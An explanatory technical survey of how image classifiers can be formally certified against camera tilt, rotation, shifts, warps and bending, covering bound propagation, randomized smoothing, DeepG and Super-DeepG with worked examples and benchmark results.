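# Certifying vision models against 3D and non-rigid transformations: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

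## What does it mean to certify a vision model against a transformation?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image, represented as a grid of pixel values, and outputs a prediction about it, such as a label for the object it shows. Small changes to the image can make the model fail even when a person would see no important difference. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the model's output stays correct for every input in a stated set. Most research on certificates defines this set as all images whose pixel values differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount. A harder branch of the field defines it by the physical change that produces the new images, such as a camera turning or an object bending.

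Take a car with a forward-facing camera and a network that classifies traffic signs. When the driver brakes, the nose of the car dips and the camera tilts with it, by at most three degrees either way, say. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use a case of this kind, a stop sign in front of a camera whose exact position and orientation are uncertain. Write x for the photograph from the level camera, y for its correct label, φ(x, α) for the photograph the camera would have taken at a tilt of α degrees, and h for the classifier. The guarantee wanted is then

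h(φ(x, α)) = y for every α from −3° to 3°.

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) state the goal of certification in nearly the same form, but replace the tilt with any transformation parameter, a number that sets how far a transformation goes.

A person supplies the label y, because the formula does not define a stop sign. The formula also assumes that a tilted view of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, so we cannot prove that a network does its whole job and can only verify narrower properties that people can state.

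### Tests, attacks and certificates

A test checks the classifier only at chosen tilts. An engineer could photograph the sign at every tenth of a degree from −3° to 3°, sixty-one photographs in all, and the classifier could label every one correctly. It might still fail at 1.234°, because the range is continuous and no finite set of photographs can cover every angle.

An attack uses a search algorithm to find values of α that lower the score for "stop sign". If the search finds a wrong label, that one counterexample refutes the formula. If it finds none, the formula may still be false. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recall that stronger pixel attacks later broke many defences that had looked solid. A certificate covers every α in the range, including values no attack has tried.

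Each certificate concerns one photograph. To describe a whole model, researchers report its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network labels 940 of 1,000 photographs correctly at zero tilt, that an attack finds a damaging tilt for 100 of those, and that a certifier proves the formula for 700. The certified accuracy is 70%, and the share of photographs on which the network withstands every tilt is between 70% and 84%. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and verification as approaching one quantity from opposite sides. For each of the 140 photographs in between, either the network has a failure that the attack missed or the proof method is too weak.

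In aviation and the car industry, "certification" usually means a regulator's approval of a product. A mathematical certificate can be one piece of evidence for such approval, and Durand and colleagues, who work at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification firm Safe Intelligence, present their method as a contribution to it. But approval covers a whole system and its use, so a sign classifier with certificates against tilt for thousands of photographs could still fail a review for unrelated reasons.

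### Carrying bounds through the network

Linear bound propagation, one of the two main families of method, bounds a computation's output by carrying linear upper and lower bounds through each step. Its simplest version uses plain intervals, and one neuron is enough to show how it works. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and then applies a simple non-linear function. This is very often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

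Suppose that over the range of tilts, a pixel a stays between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a pixel b stays between 0.3 and 0.7. A neuron computes ReLU(2a − b − 0.4). The sum is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2(0.4) − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.3. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 2(0.6) − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.5. The ReLU turns the interval [−0.3, 0.5] into [0, 0.5]. The next layer takes that interval as input, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network labels the image a stop sign at every tilt in the range.

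Intervals are quick to compute but often much too wide, because they don't capture how quantities are related. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. The neuron above can have the same problem. Let t run from −1 to 1 as the tilt runs from −3° to 3°, and let a = 0.5 + 0.1t and b = 0.5 + 0.2t. Both pixels have the same ranges as before, but the terms in t cancel, so 2a − b − 0.4 equals 0.1 at every tilt. Unlike intervals, bounds that are linear in t preserve this cancellation.

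A pixel's value traces a curve as the camera's tilt angle changes, so a certifier first encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) set up the problem this way for rotations and similar transformations in *Certified geometric robustness*, and point out that intervals are the special case in which both lines are horizontal. The lines for all pixels define an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every possible image and usually many impossible ones.

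Each ReLU whose input z can be either positive or negative adds more slack. For z between −0.3 and 0.5, the tightest straight line above the ReLU is 0.625(z + 0.3), which is about 0.19 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how tools adjust this slope at each neuron by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Even with these adjustments, slack adds up from layer to layer.

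A method is sound if it never issues a false certificate for the set it was given, and complete if it certifies every case in which the guarantee is true. The two properties are independent. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of an attack that answers "safe" whenever it finds no counterexample. This attack is complete, because it never rejects a truly safe case, but it is not sound. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Loose bounds can prevent it from certifying a safe case, but they cannot produce a false certificate. When the bounds fail to separate the classes, the only justified answer is "unknown". In the field's yearly competition, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural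 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Branch and bound can resolve many of the unknown results. It divides the problem, bounds each part separately, and keeps dividing until every part is proved or one yields a counterexample (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). One way to divide is partitioning, which cuts the parameter range into small cells. A pixel varies less between 0° and 1° than between −3° and 3°, so straight lines fit it more closely over the smaller range. Another way is to split a neuron into the case z < 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, and the case z ≥ 0, where it outputs z. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so its slack disappears. However, twenty undecided neurons can produce 2²⁰ cases, about a million, and Li and colleagues note in their survey that the running time of every complete verifier they cover grows exponentially in the worst case.

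A verifier that is complete for an over-approximation of the transformed images can still return a counterexample that no tilt produces. That counterexample is not a failure of the network under tilt, and the remedy is a tighter over-approximation.

Soundness is also limited because it applies to the network as a function on real numbers. On a computer, rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. LeCates and Wu state that their tool's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to such rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds on the real-number function can fail to contain the deployed network's output.

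### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, the other main family, needs no access to the inside of the network. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, which returns the majority vote of f over randomly perturbed inputs. In the basic version the perturbation is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Suppose f gives the noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then guarantees that g returns A for every image closer to x than

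R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a fraction p of the probability lies. The cautious choice p_B = 1 − p_A simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of this size allows a hundred values to change by roughly 30 brightness steps each, out of the usual 255.

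The radius of 1.16 is the distance from x to the decision boundary in the worst case. Of all classifiers that label 99% of the noisy copies A, the most fragile has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the change, 2.326 standard deviations from x. Changing the image in that direction moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary, and A remains the majority label until the centre reaches it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

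The guarantee is probabilistic because p_A can't be computed exactly for a large network and has to be estimated by sampling. In the standard setting, the procedure draws 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate label and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence limit for p_A, with a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Unless the limit is too high, the guarantee covers every image within the radius, so the 0.1% is not the share of those images that g mislabels. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified, which is just under 4σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

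The certificate applies to the smoothed model g, not to the original network f, which may still mislabel x or an image very close to it. A car that relies on the guarantee therefore has to run g, classifying many noisy copies of every camera frame and counting the votes. Sometimes the count will be too close to give an answer.

A tilt can change many pixels at once, so a limit on pixel distance describes it poorly. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) therefore adds noise to the transformation parameter. For rotation, the smoothed model takes a vote over its predictions on randomly rotated copies of the image, and the certified radius is measured in degrees. The smoothing theorem still applies if transformations add up, so that rotating by 2° and then by 1° equals rotating by 3°. Digital images satisfy this only approximately,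 because each rotation interpolates between pixels.

### From flat images to bending objects

How hard a certificate is to obtain depends on how many numbers are needed to specify the transformation and whether the original photograph contains everything the new image will show. Durand and colleagues roughly order image changes by their distance from the original photograph. Pixel noise is nearest, followed by flat transformations, changes of viewpoint, and then effects such as snow or lens flare.

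Flat image transformations rotate, scale, shear or shift a photograph as if it were a print on a table. One or a few numbers specify each transformation. Each pixel in the new image takes its value from a position in the old image, which a short formula gives.

Camera motion needs a model of how a scene becomes an image. The usual one is the pinhole camera, in which light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through a single point, the camera centre, to a flat image plane. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at

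u = F·X/Z + u₀, v = F·Y/Z + v₀,

where F is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the middle of the image. With F = 1,000, a sign half a metre to the right appears 25 pixels from the middle at a distance of 20 metres, and 50 pixels from it at 10 metres.

The camera pose is the camera's position and orientation, described by three shifts and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw). A certifier can state the allowed motion as a box, which gives a range for each of these six numbers. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), a paper on camera-guided robots, uses a box of one degree and one millimetre in each direction.

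If the camera only turns, the depth Z drops out of the calculation, and the same formula relates the old view to the new one whatever the scene contains. For example, a pitch of 3° moves the middle of the image by about 52 pixels when F = 1,000, for a near sign and a distant hill alike. If the camera shifts, the change in the image also depends on depth. Two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign, are still related by an exact map called a homography. But in a scene with depth, near objects move further across the image than far ones (parallax), and surfaces come into view that the first photograph did not show, so one photograph no longer determines the next. The camera on the braking car both turns and shifts, because it sits some way from the axis about which the car pitches.

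A certifier can overcome this with a 3D model of the scene. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses indoor scenes stored as dense point clouds, which are sets of 3D points sampled from surfaces. It moves a virtual camera by tiny amounts along or around one axis and gives the competing tools the lowest and highest value of every pixel.

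An image warp can move each pixel by a different amount, and a deformation field lists these displacements. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, each with a horizontal and a vertical displacement, so its field contains more than 100,000 numbers. A warp is simpler than a camera shift in that it doesn't depend on depth, but it has far more parameters. Halving the range of each of six camera pose parameters gives 64 cells to certify, whereas halving 100,000 ranges gives more cells than any computer could check. The set of allowed warps must also limit how far pixels move and how sharply the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ, since an unrestricted warp could scramble the picture.

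Deformation of the 3D object itself combines these difficulties. If a lorry hits the stop sign and folds the plate, the certifier has to describe how every part of the surface moves and then how the result appears to the camera, where the fold may hide half the lettering and change how light falls on the rest. A slightly bent stop sign is still a stop sign, but at some point even a person could not read it, so a guarantee that the output stays "correct" requires someone to decide how much bending is too much.

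## Why does a guarantee against pixel noise not cover a change of viewpoint or shape?

Most pixel certificates cover all images within a fixed distance of a given one, a set known as an ℓp ball. The p indicates which norm measures the distance, such as the ℓ2 norm from the smoothing theorem or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel. Both norms are small for faint noise but can be very large for a movement that a person would hardly notice.

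### A shift of one pixel

Suppose the left half of a 32 by 32 pixel image is black (0) and the right half is white (1). Shifting the image one pixel to the left and filling the gap at the right border with white moves the edge by one column, so 32 pixels change from black to white and the other 992 stay the same. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible. The ℓ2 distance is √32, or about 5.7.

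Certified radii are much smaller than this. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) charts the field's progress with ℓ2 certificates of radius 36/255, about 0.14. If the picture shifts by a fraction s of a pixel, interpolation gives the 32 edge pixels the value s, so the ℓ2 distance is 5.7s. A radius of 0.14 therefore covers shifts of up to one fortieth of a pixel.

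More recent figures are similar in size. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares verifiers on a small network with one hidden layer. At a radius of 0.1, they certified 12%, 52% or 86% of inputs, depending on the verifier. The standard version of the strongest one took more than five hours per image, and its fastest variant reached the same 86% in 45 minutes. At a radius of 0.12, the 52% fell to 14%. By either norm, the one-pixel shift is more than eight times as large as these radii.

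Randomized smoothing can certify larger radii, but only by adding more noise. The largest radius it can certify is just under four times the standard deviation of the noise, so covering a distance of 5.7 would take a standard deviation of about 1.5. That is one and a half times the difference between black and white, and would destroy most of the detail in an ordinary photograph.

Even if a better verifier removed these limits, a larger ball would still be the wrong set. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so only a classifier that gives all images the same label could have a certificate at that radius. A radius of 0.5, which a half-pixel shift requires, is still too large to certify both a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog. Every image lies within 0.5 of the uniform mid-grey image, so the classifier would have to label the grey image both "cat" and "dog".

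The ℓ2 norm has the same problem. Suppose that turning 20 black pixels white makes a handwritten 3 into an 8. The two images are then √20, or about 4.5, apart. Their certified balls cannot overlap, so they cannot both have a radius above about 2.2. But moving the 3 sideways by one pixel changes pixels along both sides of every upright stroke, and can easily change more than 20 of them. Any ball around the 3 that contains the shifted 3 then also contains the 8.

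### Pixels that move together

A certifier can replace the ball with a box that gives each pixel its own exact range. For the edge image and shifts from zero to one pixel, the box is much tighter than the ball, because 992 pixels have a fixed value and only 32 range from 0 to 1. In any shifted image, those 32 pixels all have the same value, but the box lets them vary independently. It therefore includes about four billion (2³²) ways to colour that column in pure black and white, of which a shift can produce only two, all black and all white.

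These impossible images can prevent a proof. A network might measure how ragged an edge is by adding up the differences between vertical neighbours in the column. This sum is 0 at every shift, but it can reach 31 within the box. If a classifier uses straight edges to recognise a road sign, the certifier has to allow for signs with ragged edges, and may fail to certify a network that no shift can fool.

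Ruoss, Baader and colleagues measured the effect for non-rigid warps in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2021). They certified classifiers of handwritten digits against warps that move each pixel by up to a set distance. If every pixel may move independently, the box, which gives each pixel its own range of values, is exact for a grey-scale image, because each image in it can be produced by some warp. Many of these images are ragged. Smooth warps, in which neighbouring pixels move by nearly the same amount, produce only a small part of the box. For one small network and movements of up to 0.4 of a pixel, they certified 6 of 100 test images with the box alone. They certified 77 after they limited the difference between neighbouring displacements to 0.001 of a pixel and included that limit in the calculation.

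The 77 certificates cover a smaller set of warps than the 6, so part of the gain comes from a weaker guarantee. Linear bound propagation also contributed to the low figure, along with the box. A slower solver that represents the network exactly certified 89 of the 100 images with the same box and 99 with the smoothness limit. At least 83 images were therefore safe throughout the box, even for the impossible images it contains, but linear bound propagation could not prove it. Wide pixel ranges leave more neurons undecided, which loosens the bounds.

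### Hidden surfaces, jumps and curved paths

Shifting a flat picture moves material already in it, but a new viewpoint may show surfaces that the original photograph doesn't contain. For example, two delivery vans might look identical from the front, though one has plain sides and the other has a large picture of a stop sign on its side. A camera straight ahead takes the same photograph x of both, but when it moves two metres to the left, the photographs differ. No function φ(x, α) can therefore turn the first photograph into the second for a sideways camera movement α, because the same x and α would need to give two different results.

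Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) met this obstacle in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* when they extended randomized smoothing to camera viewpoints (ViewRS). They could not derive a new view from one image, so they replaced interpolation with a renderer that draws each view from a radiance field, a stored 3D scene learned from many photographs.

Even a complete 3D model does not remove the problem of occlusion, where one object passes in front of another. Suppose a camera looks past a dark post 2 metres away at a bright wall 20 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 1 centimetre sideways moves the post by 5 pixels in the image and the wall by half a pixel. A pixel next to the post shows the wall until the post covers it, and then its value might fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

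Many bounding methods use a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the camera by a distance d changes a pixel's value by at most L·d. A certifier can then compute the pixel at a few camera positions and bound it everywhere in between. If each pixel shows the colour along a single line of sight, its value jumps at the edge of the post and no finite L exists. A real sensor averages the light over each pixel's area, which turns the jump into a steep slope. In this example the edge of the post crosses the pixel in about 2 millimetres of camera movement, so the value changes by 0.4 per millimetre. To keep the pixel's range below 0.1, the camera's movement would have to be divided into cells a quarter of a millimetre wide. Durand and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no object comes between the camera and the flat surface they study.

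Perspective also makes a point's position in the image change nonlinearly with distance. The sign in the pinhole example, which moved from 25 to 50 pixels from the middle as its distance fell from 20 to 10 metres, appears at 33 pixels when it is 15 metres away. A straight line between the two end positions would put it at 37.5. Pixel values add further bends to the curve, because the point's path crosses light and dark parts of the picture. In an example from Durand and colleagues, the camera yaws from 0° to 10° and one pixel on a traffic sign goes from black to white and then to grey. Two straight lines can enclose such a curve only loosely. Flat rotation also makes pixels follow curved paths, but perspective adds a division by depth, which makes the formula discontinuous where the depth reaches zero.

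All of this can happen even if the camera stays still, when the object itself bends. The edge of a fold in a metal sign causes the same jumps as the edge of the post.

### How vision models cope with new viewpoints

Dong, Ruan and colleagues showed in *ViewFool* (2022) that it is easy to find viewpoints that fool ordinary classifiers. They learned a radiance field for each of 100 realistic 3D models of everyday objects, using 100 images per object. A search algorithm then varied the six numbers that describe the camera's pose to raise the classifier's error, and the camera could circle the whole object. They searched for regions of viewpoints that cause errors, not single points, because nobody can place a real camera at an exact pose and a rendering always differs slightly from a photograph.

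ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled 81% of the ordinary views correctly and 46% of the views from random viewpoints within the search range. For 98 of the 100 objects, the search found a viewpoint that made the network fail, and 91 of these failures remained when Dong and colleagues replaced the radiance field with the original 3D model. They also filmed eight real objects with a camera held close to the predicted viewpoint. The network mislabelled at least 81% of the video frames for every object except an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

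Dong and colleagues turned 10,000 of the renderings into a benchmark, ImageNet-V, and tested 40 classifiers on it. Most were right on 70% to 80% of ordinary views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The classifiers that had adversarial training against pixel noise (training on images altered by an attack) also did poorly.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the larger ImageNet-V+ in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, using an improved search that finds several separate regions of bad viewpoints for each object. The dataset contains about 100,000 images of 1,000 objects, and the best of 40 standard models scored 29% on it. A network they trained on such viewpoints scored 75%, but the same kind of training helped much less on photographs. It raised ResNet-50 from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a collection of real objects in unusual positions.

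The views in both benchmarks were chosen for their difficulty, so the scores do not show how often a classifier fails in ordinary use. The benchmarks also allow views from all the way around the object, so a classifier could fail on ImageNet-V and still be safe for every tilt between −3° and 3°.

No classifier could be expected to recognize an object from some views. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unusual views from accidental ones, in which the camera lines up with the object so that its shape disappears, as with a painting seen exactly edge-on. In its tests on renderings of household products, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had the right category among its five best guesses for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual views and 3% of accidental views. Whoever sets the range of a viewpoint certificate has to leave out accidental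 views, since a guarantee that the label stays "painting" makes little sense for an image of a thin line.

Recent models show the same weakness to different degrees. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well image models mark out objects from new viewpoints. SigLIP2 and TIPS lost much of their accuracy at extreme angles, while DINOv3 and CLIP lost less.

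The results are more striking for vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clinical test of spatial memory. A model sees a computer-generated landscape with four peaks and has to pick out the same landscape from four new images, in which the colours and textures have changed. GPT-5.6 Luna was right every time when the viewpoint stayed the same, but only 31% of the time when the camera had moved 45° or more around the scene. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 65% to 39%. Guessing gives 25%, and one human observer scored 82% on the rotated images. When the wrong answers differed more in layout, the two models recovered to 55% and 85%, so they retain some coarse spatial information. In the Qwen2.5-VL family of open models, increasing the size from 3 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy from 30% to 75% at the original viewpoint but lowered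 it from 29% to 20% on the rotated images.

Frey's results are only indirect evidence about certified classifiers, because turns of 45° are far larger than the ranges in most certificates and remembering a landscape is a different task from naming a sign. Other tests gave similar results, though. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) finds that vision-language models reliably detect that an object has turned but not by how much, and in *PROGRESSLM* (2026) most models became much worse at judging the progress of a task when the camera view changed. None of these studies searched a continuous range for the worst viewpoint, so worst-case performance can be no higher than the scores they report.

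### Are pixel certificates still worth having?

Mangal and colleagues argue that resistance to small pixel changes is a minimal requirement, because a network whose answer depends on invisible noise is using something other than the object in the picture. They are responding to critics who call ℓp balls too weak a test, because real attackers do not keep to them, and too strong, because an attacker would need control over every pixel. The same requirement applies to networks with geometric certificates, since a network could be provably safe at every tilt and still fail when the sensor adds noise to a tilted image.

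They also call ℓp robustness the "bedrock" of other kinds, which is largely right about the mathematics. The rotated copies of an image do not form an ℓp ball, but their angles form an interval, which is a ball in one dimension. Likewise, a box of camera poses is an ℓ∞ ball in six dimensions once each parameter is suitably scaled. Linear bounds and the smoothing theorem work on such parameters as well as on pixels. But the certificates themselves don't carry over, because a radius in pixel values can't be read as a number of degrees. The mathematics also needs a known, well-behaved map from camera pose to image, and hidden surfaces and occlusion jumps make such a map hard to obtain.

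Mangal and colleagues cite findings that training for ℓp robustness also improves other kinds of robustness. The ImageNet-V results give reason to doubt that this extends to viewpoint changes, since pixel-based adversarial training did not give good results on that dataset. The evidence isn't decisive, because adversarial training differs from training for certificates and ImageNet-V contains only extreme viewpoints.

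Their remaining argument for pixel norms is that nobody can write down a formula for "means the same to a person". A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate unsound. This is a good reason to distrust certificates for meaning in general, but it applies less to certificates for camera motion, because anyone with a model of the scene can state a range of camera poses exactly, without a judge. Bending is harder, because a person still has to decide how much is too much.

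Pixel certificates can help prove geometric ones. For the edge image, 21 overlapping ℓ2 balls of radius 0.14, centred on images at evenly spaced shifts, cover every shift from zero to one pixel. None of the balls has to be large enough to reach another class. The certifier needs the image at each of the 21 shifts, which interpolation provides for a flat picture. For the van photographed from the front, the intermediate images would have to come from a 3D model that includes the van's side.

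## What can be guaranteed when a flat image is rotated, scaled or shifted?

A program can compute any rotated copy of a flat picture from the original photograph, because rotation only moves colours that are already there. To fill the pixel at position (i, j), measured from the centre of the image, the program works backwards to the place in the original from which the colour comes. For a rotation by θ, that place is

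u = i·cos θ + j·sin θ, v = −i·sin θ + j·cos θ.

The rules for other flat transformations are simpler. Pixel (i, j) of the transformed image takes its value from the original at (i − s, j − t) for a shift by (s, t), at (i/λ, j/λ) for a scaling by a factor λ, and at (i − m·j, j) for a shear by a factor m, which slants the picture.

The reading position usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the most common remedy, averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. For example, the pixel ten places to the right of the centre, after a rotation of 20°, reads the original at (9.40, −3.42). Its new value is 35% of the pixel at (9, −3), 25% of the one at (9, −4), 23% of the one at (10, −3) and 17% of the one at (10, −4). In general, if x(k, l) is the original value at (k, l), the new value is

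p(θ) = Σ x(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|),

where the sum runs over all pixels but at most four terms differ from zero. A certificate for flat rotation is a statement about images made with this formula.

As θ runs from −30° to 30°, the reading position of that pixel travels along an arc about ten pixels long. Each time it crosses a line of the pixel grid, p depends on a different set of neighbours and its slope can change abruptly, though p itself never jumps. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) studies these kinks near zero transformation, where every reading position lies exactly on a pixel. Take a pixel of value 1 between two neighbours of value 0.2. Moving its reading position sideways by a distance t, in either direction, lowers its value to 1 − 0.8|t|. If a rotation moves the position 0.3 to the right and a shift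 moves it 0.3 to the left, the movements cancel and the value stays at 1, but adding their separate effects predicts a fall of 0.48.

When Bounja and Sakat predicted whether a combined transformation would change a classifier's label by adding the separate effects, the predictions were wrong in 11.97% of cases. Modelling the combination reduced this modestly, to 10.23%. Certification can't allow even a small error of this kind, so a certifier has to bound a combined transformation as one function.

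### Fitting, checking and shifting a line

The earliest method for certifying rotations carried intervals through each operation in turn, from the sines and cosines to the interpolation, and lost precision at every step. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues instead treat the whole chain as one function of the rotation angle and enclose it between two straight lines. They illustrate their system, DeepG, with one pixel of a handwritten digit and rotations from 0 to π/4 radians (45°).

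DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming then finds the line that has the smallest average gap to these five points without passing above any of them. This line is 1.07 − 0.90θ, which touches the first and last points. It is not yet a valid lower bound, because it equals 1.07 at θ = 0 and no pixel can be brighter than 1.

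DeepG next measures how far the line rises above the true curve anywhere in the range. Let e(θ) be the line minus the pixel value. DeepG bounds the derivative of e with interval arithmetic, which gives a Lipschitz constant L for e. In a slice of the range with centre c and half-width r, e is then at most e(c) + L·r. DeepG computes this limit for a few slices, splits the slice with the highest limit, and repeats until no slice's limit exceeds the largest value of e found so far by more than a chosen tolerance. In the example, the search returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.

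DeepG lowers the line by the sum of these two numbers, 0.10, to get 0.97 − 0.90θ, which lies below the curve at every angle from 0° to 45°. The same procedure raises an upper line until it lies above the curve. A neural network verifier then takes the lines for all pixels as its input set.

DeepG's guarantee is deterministic, even though the method picks its angles at random. If the sampled angles are unlucky, DeepG has to shift the line further, which makes the bound looser but still valid. Balunović and colleagues also prove that, with enough sampled angles, the lines get arbitrarily close to the tightest possible pair, apart from the tolerance.

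### More lines or smaller cells

One straight line below and one above fit a curve with a sharp peak badly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side. If several lines all lie below the curve, their maximum at each angle does too, so it is a valid and tighter lower bound. The minimum of several upper lines is likewise a valid upper bound. In their experiments, Batten and colleagues use two lines on each side. They fit each line closely to one part of the range but require it to be a valid bound over the whole range, and then shift the bounds as DeepG does. The enclosed region has to stay convex, so an upper bound of this kind cannot follow a dip between two peaks, and the method helps less with curves that rise and fall many times.

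Partitioning also makes the bounds tighter, but the verifier must run separately on every cell. Batten and colleagues therefore focused on undivided ranges. They tested a small convolutional network on 50 images from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. The extra lines raised the share of certified images from 20% to 48% for rotations within 10°, and from 0% to 32% for small shifts. Each case still took more than 17 minutes on average.

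The extra lines helped less when Batten and colleagues did partition the range. For MNIST rotations within 30°, split into ten cells, DeepG had certified 87.8% of images. A stronger verifier with ordinary straight lines certified 90.8%, and the extra lines raised this to 92.9%. For combined rotations and shears on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the certified share rose from DeepG's 54.2% to 65.0%. Most of that gain came from the stronger verifier, and the extra lines added only one percentage point. Most pixel curves are nearly straight over a small cell, so a second line improves the fit only slightly.

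Super-DeepG (April 2026), by Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, keeps the two straight lines but computes them quickly enough that a certifier can use many small cells. It replaces the two slow parts of DeepG with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The first formula replaces linear programming. The best lower line must touch at least one sampled point, because otherwise raising it slightly would shrink every gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sampled point and directly computes which slopes keep the line below all the others. In the example above, a line through the first point must fall by at least 0.9 per radian to stay below the last point. The shallowest such line is 1.07 − 0.90θ, the same answer as before.

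The second formula replaces the step-by-step search for the largest error. Super-DeepG cuts the cell into equal slices from the start, evaluates all the centres together and applies the Lipschitz margin to each. On the MNIST test images, no pixel could change faster than 29 units per radian, or about half the range from black to white per degree. With a tolerance of 0.001, a cell of 1° needs 247 slices. Over 60 cells and 784 pixels, that comes to almost 12 million evaluations per image. DeepG's adaptive search can skip most of the range, but it has to work through the slices in sequence.

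Cohen and colleagues ran both systems on the first 100 test images of each dataset, using networks with two or three convolutional layers and the same precision settings.

| Images and range | Cell size | Correct before transformation | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation within 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
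| MNIST, rotation within 30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, shift within 1 pixel in each direction | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation within 10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling within 1% | 1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.83 |

With 1° cells, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified every MNIST digit that the network classified correctly. The two systems certify nearly the same images because they compute nearly the same lines. Super-DeepG was 526 times as fast, partly because it ran on a graphics processor. DeepG cannot use one, so it ran on a 20-core processor, and it ran more slowly than its developers had reported.

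The two MNIST rows for rotation also help compare using more lines with using smaller cells. With 6° cells, the bounds of Batten and colleagues certify 91% of all images, while Super-DeepG certifies 86%. But Super-DeepG reaches 98% with 1° cells, and it runs faster than with 6° cells because its settings for small cells use far fewer slices. For transformations with one parameter, small cells and simple lines currently give the best results.

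Super-DeepG was also tested on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, using a ready-made network from the 2024 verification competition that had no special training for rotation. The network classified 59% of the test images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations within 5°. It divided the rotation range into 500 cells of 0.02° and took 3.73 seconds per image. On the same network, it certified 36% for scalings within 2% and 48% for shears within 2%. FGV, a verifier that trades precision for speed and works best on networks trained for it, ran out of memory before it could match the rotation result. Another 41% of the images were classified correctly but not certified for rotation, and it is unknown whether some rotation fools the network on these images or Super-DeepG's bounds are too loose.

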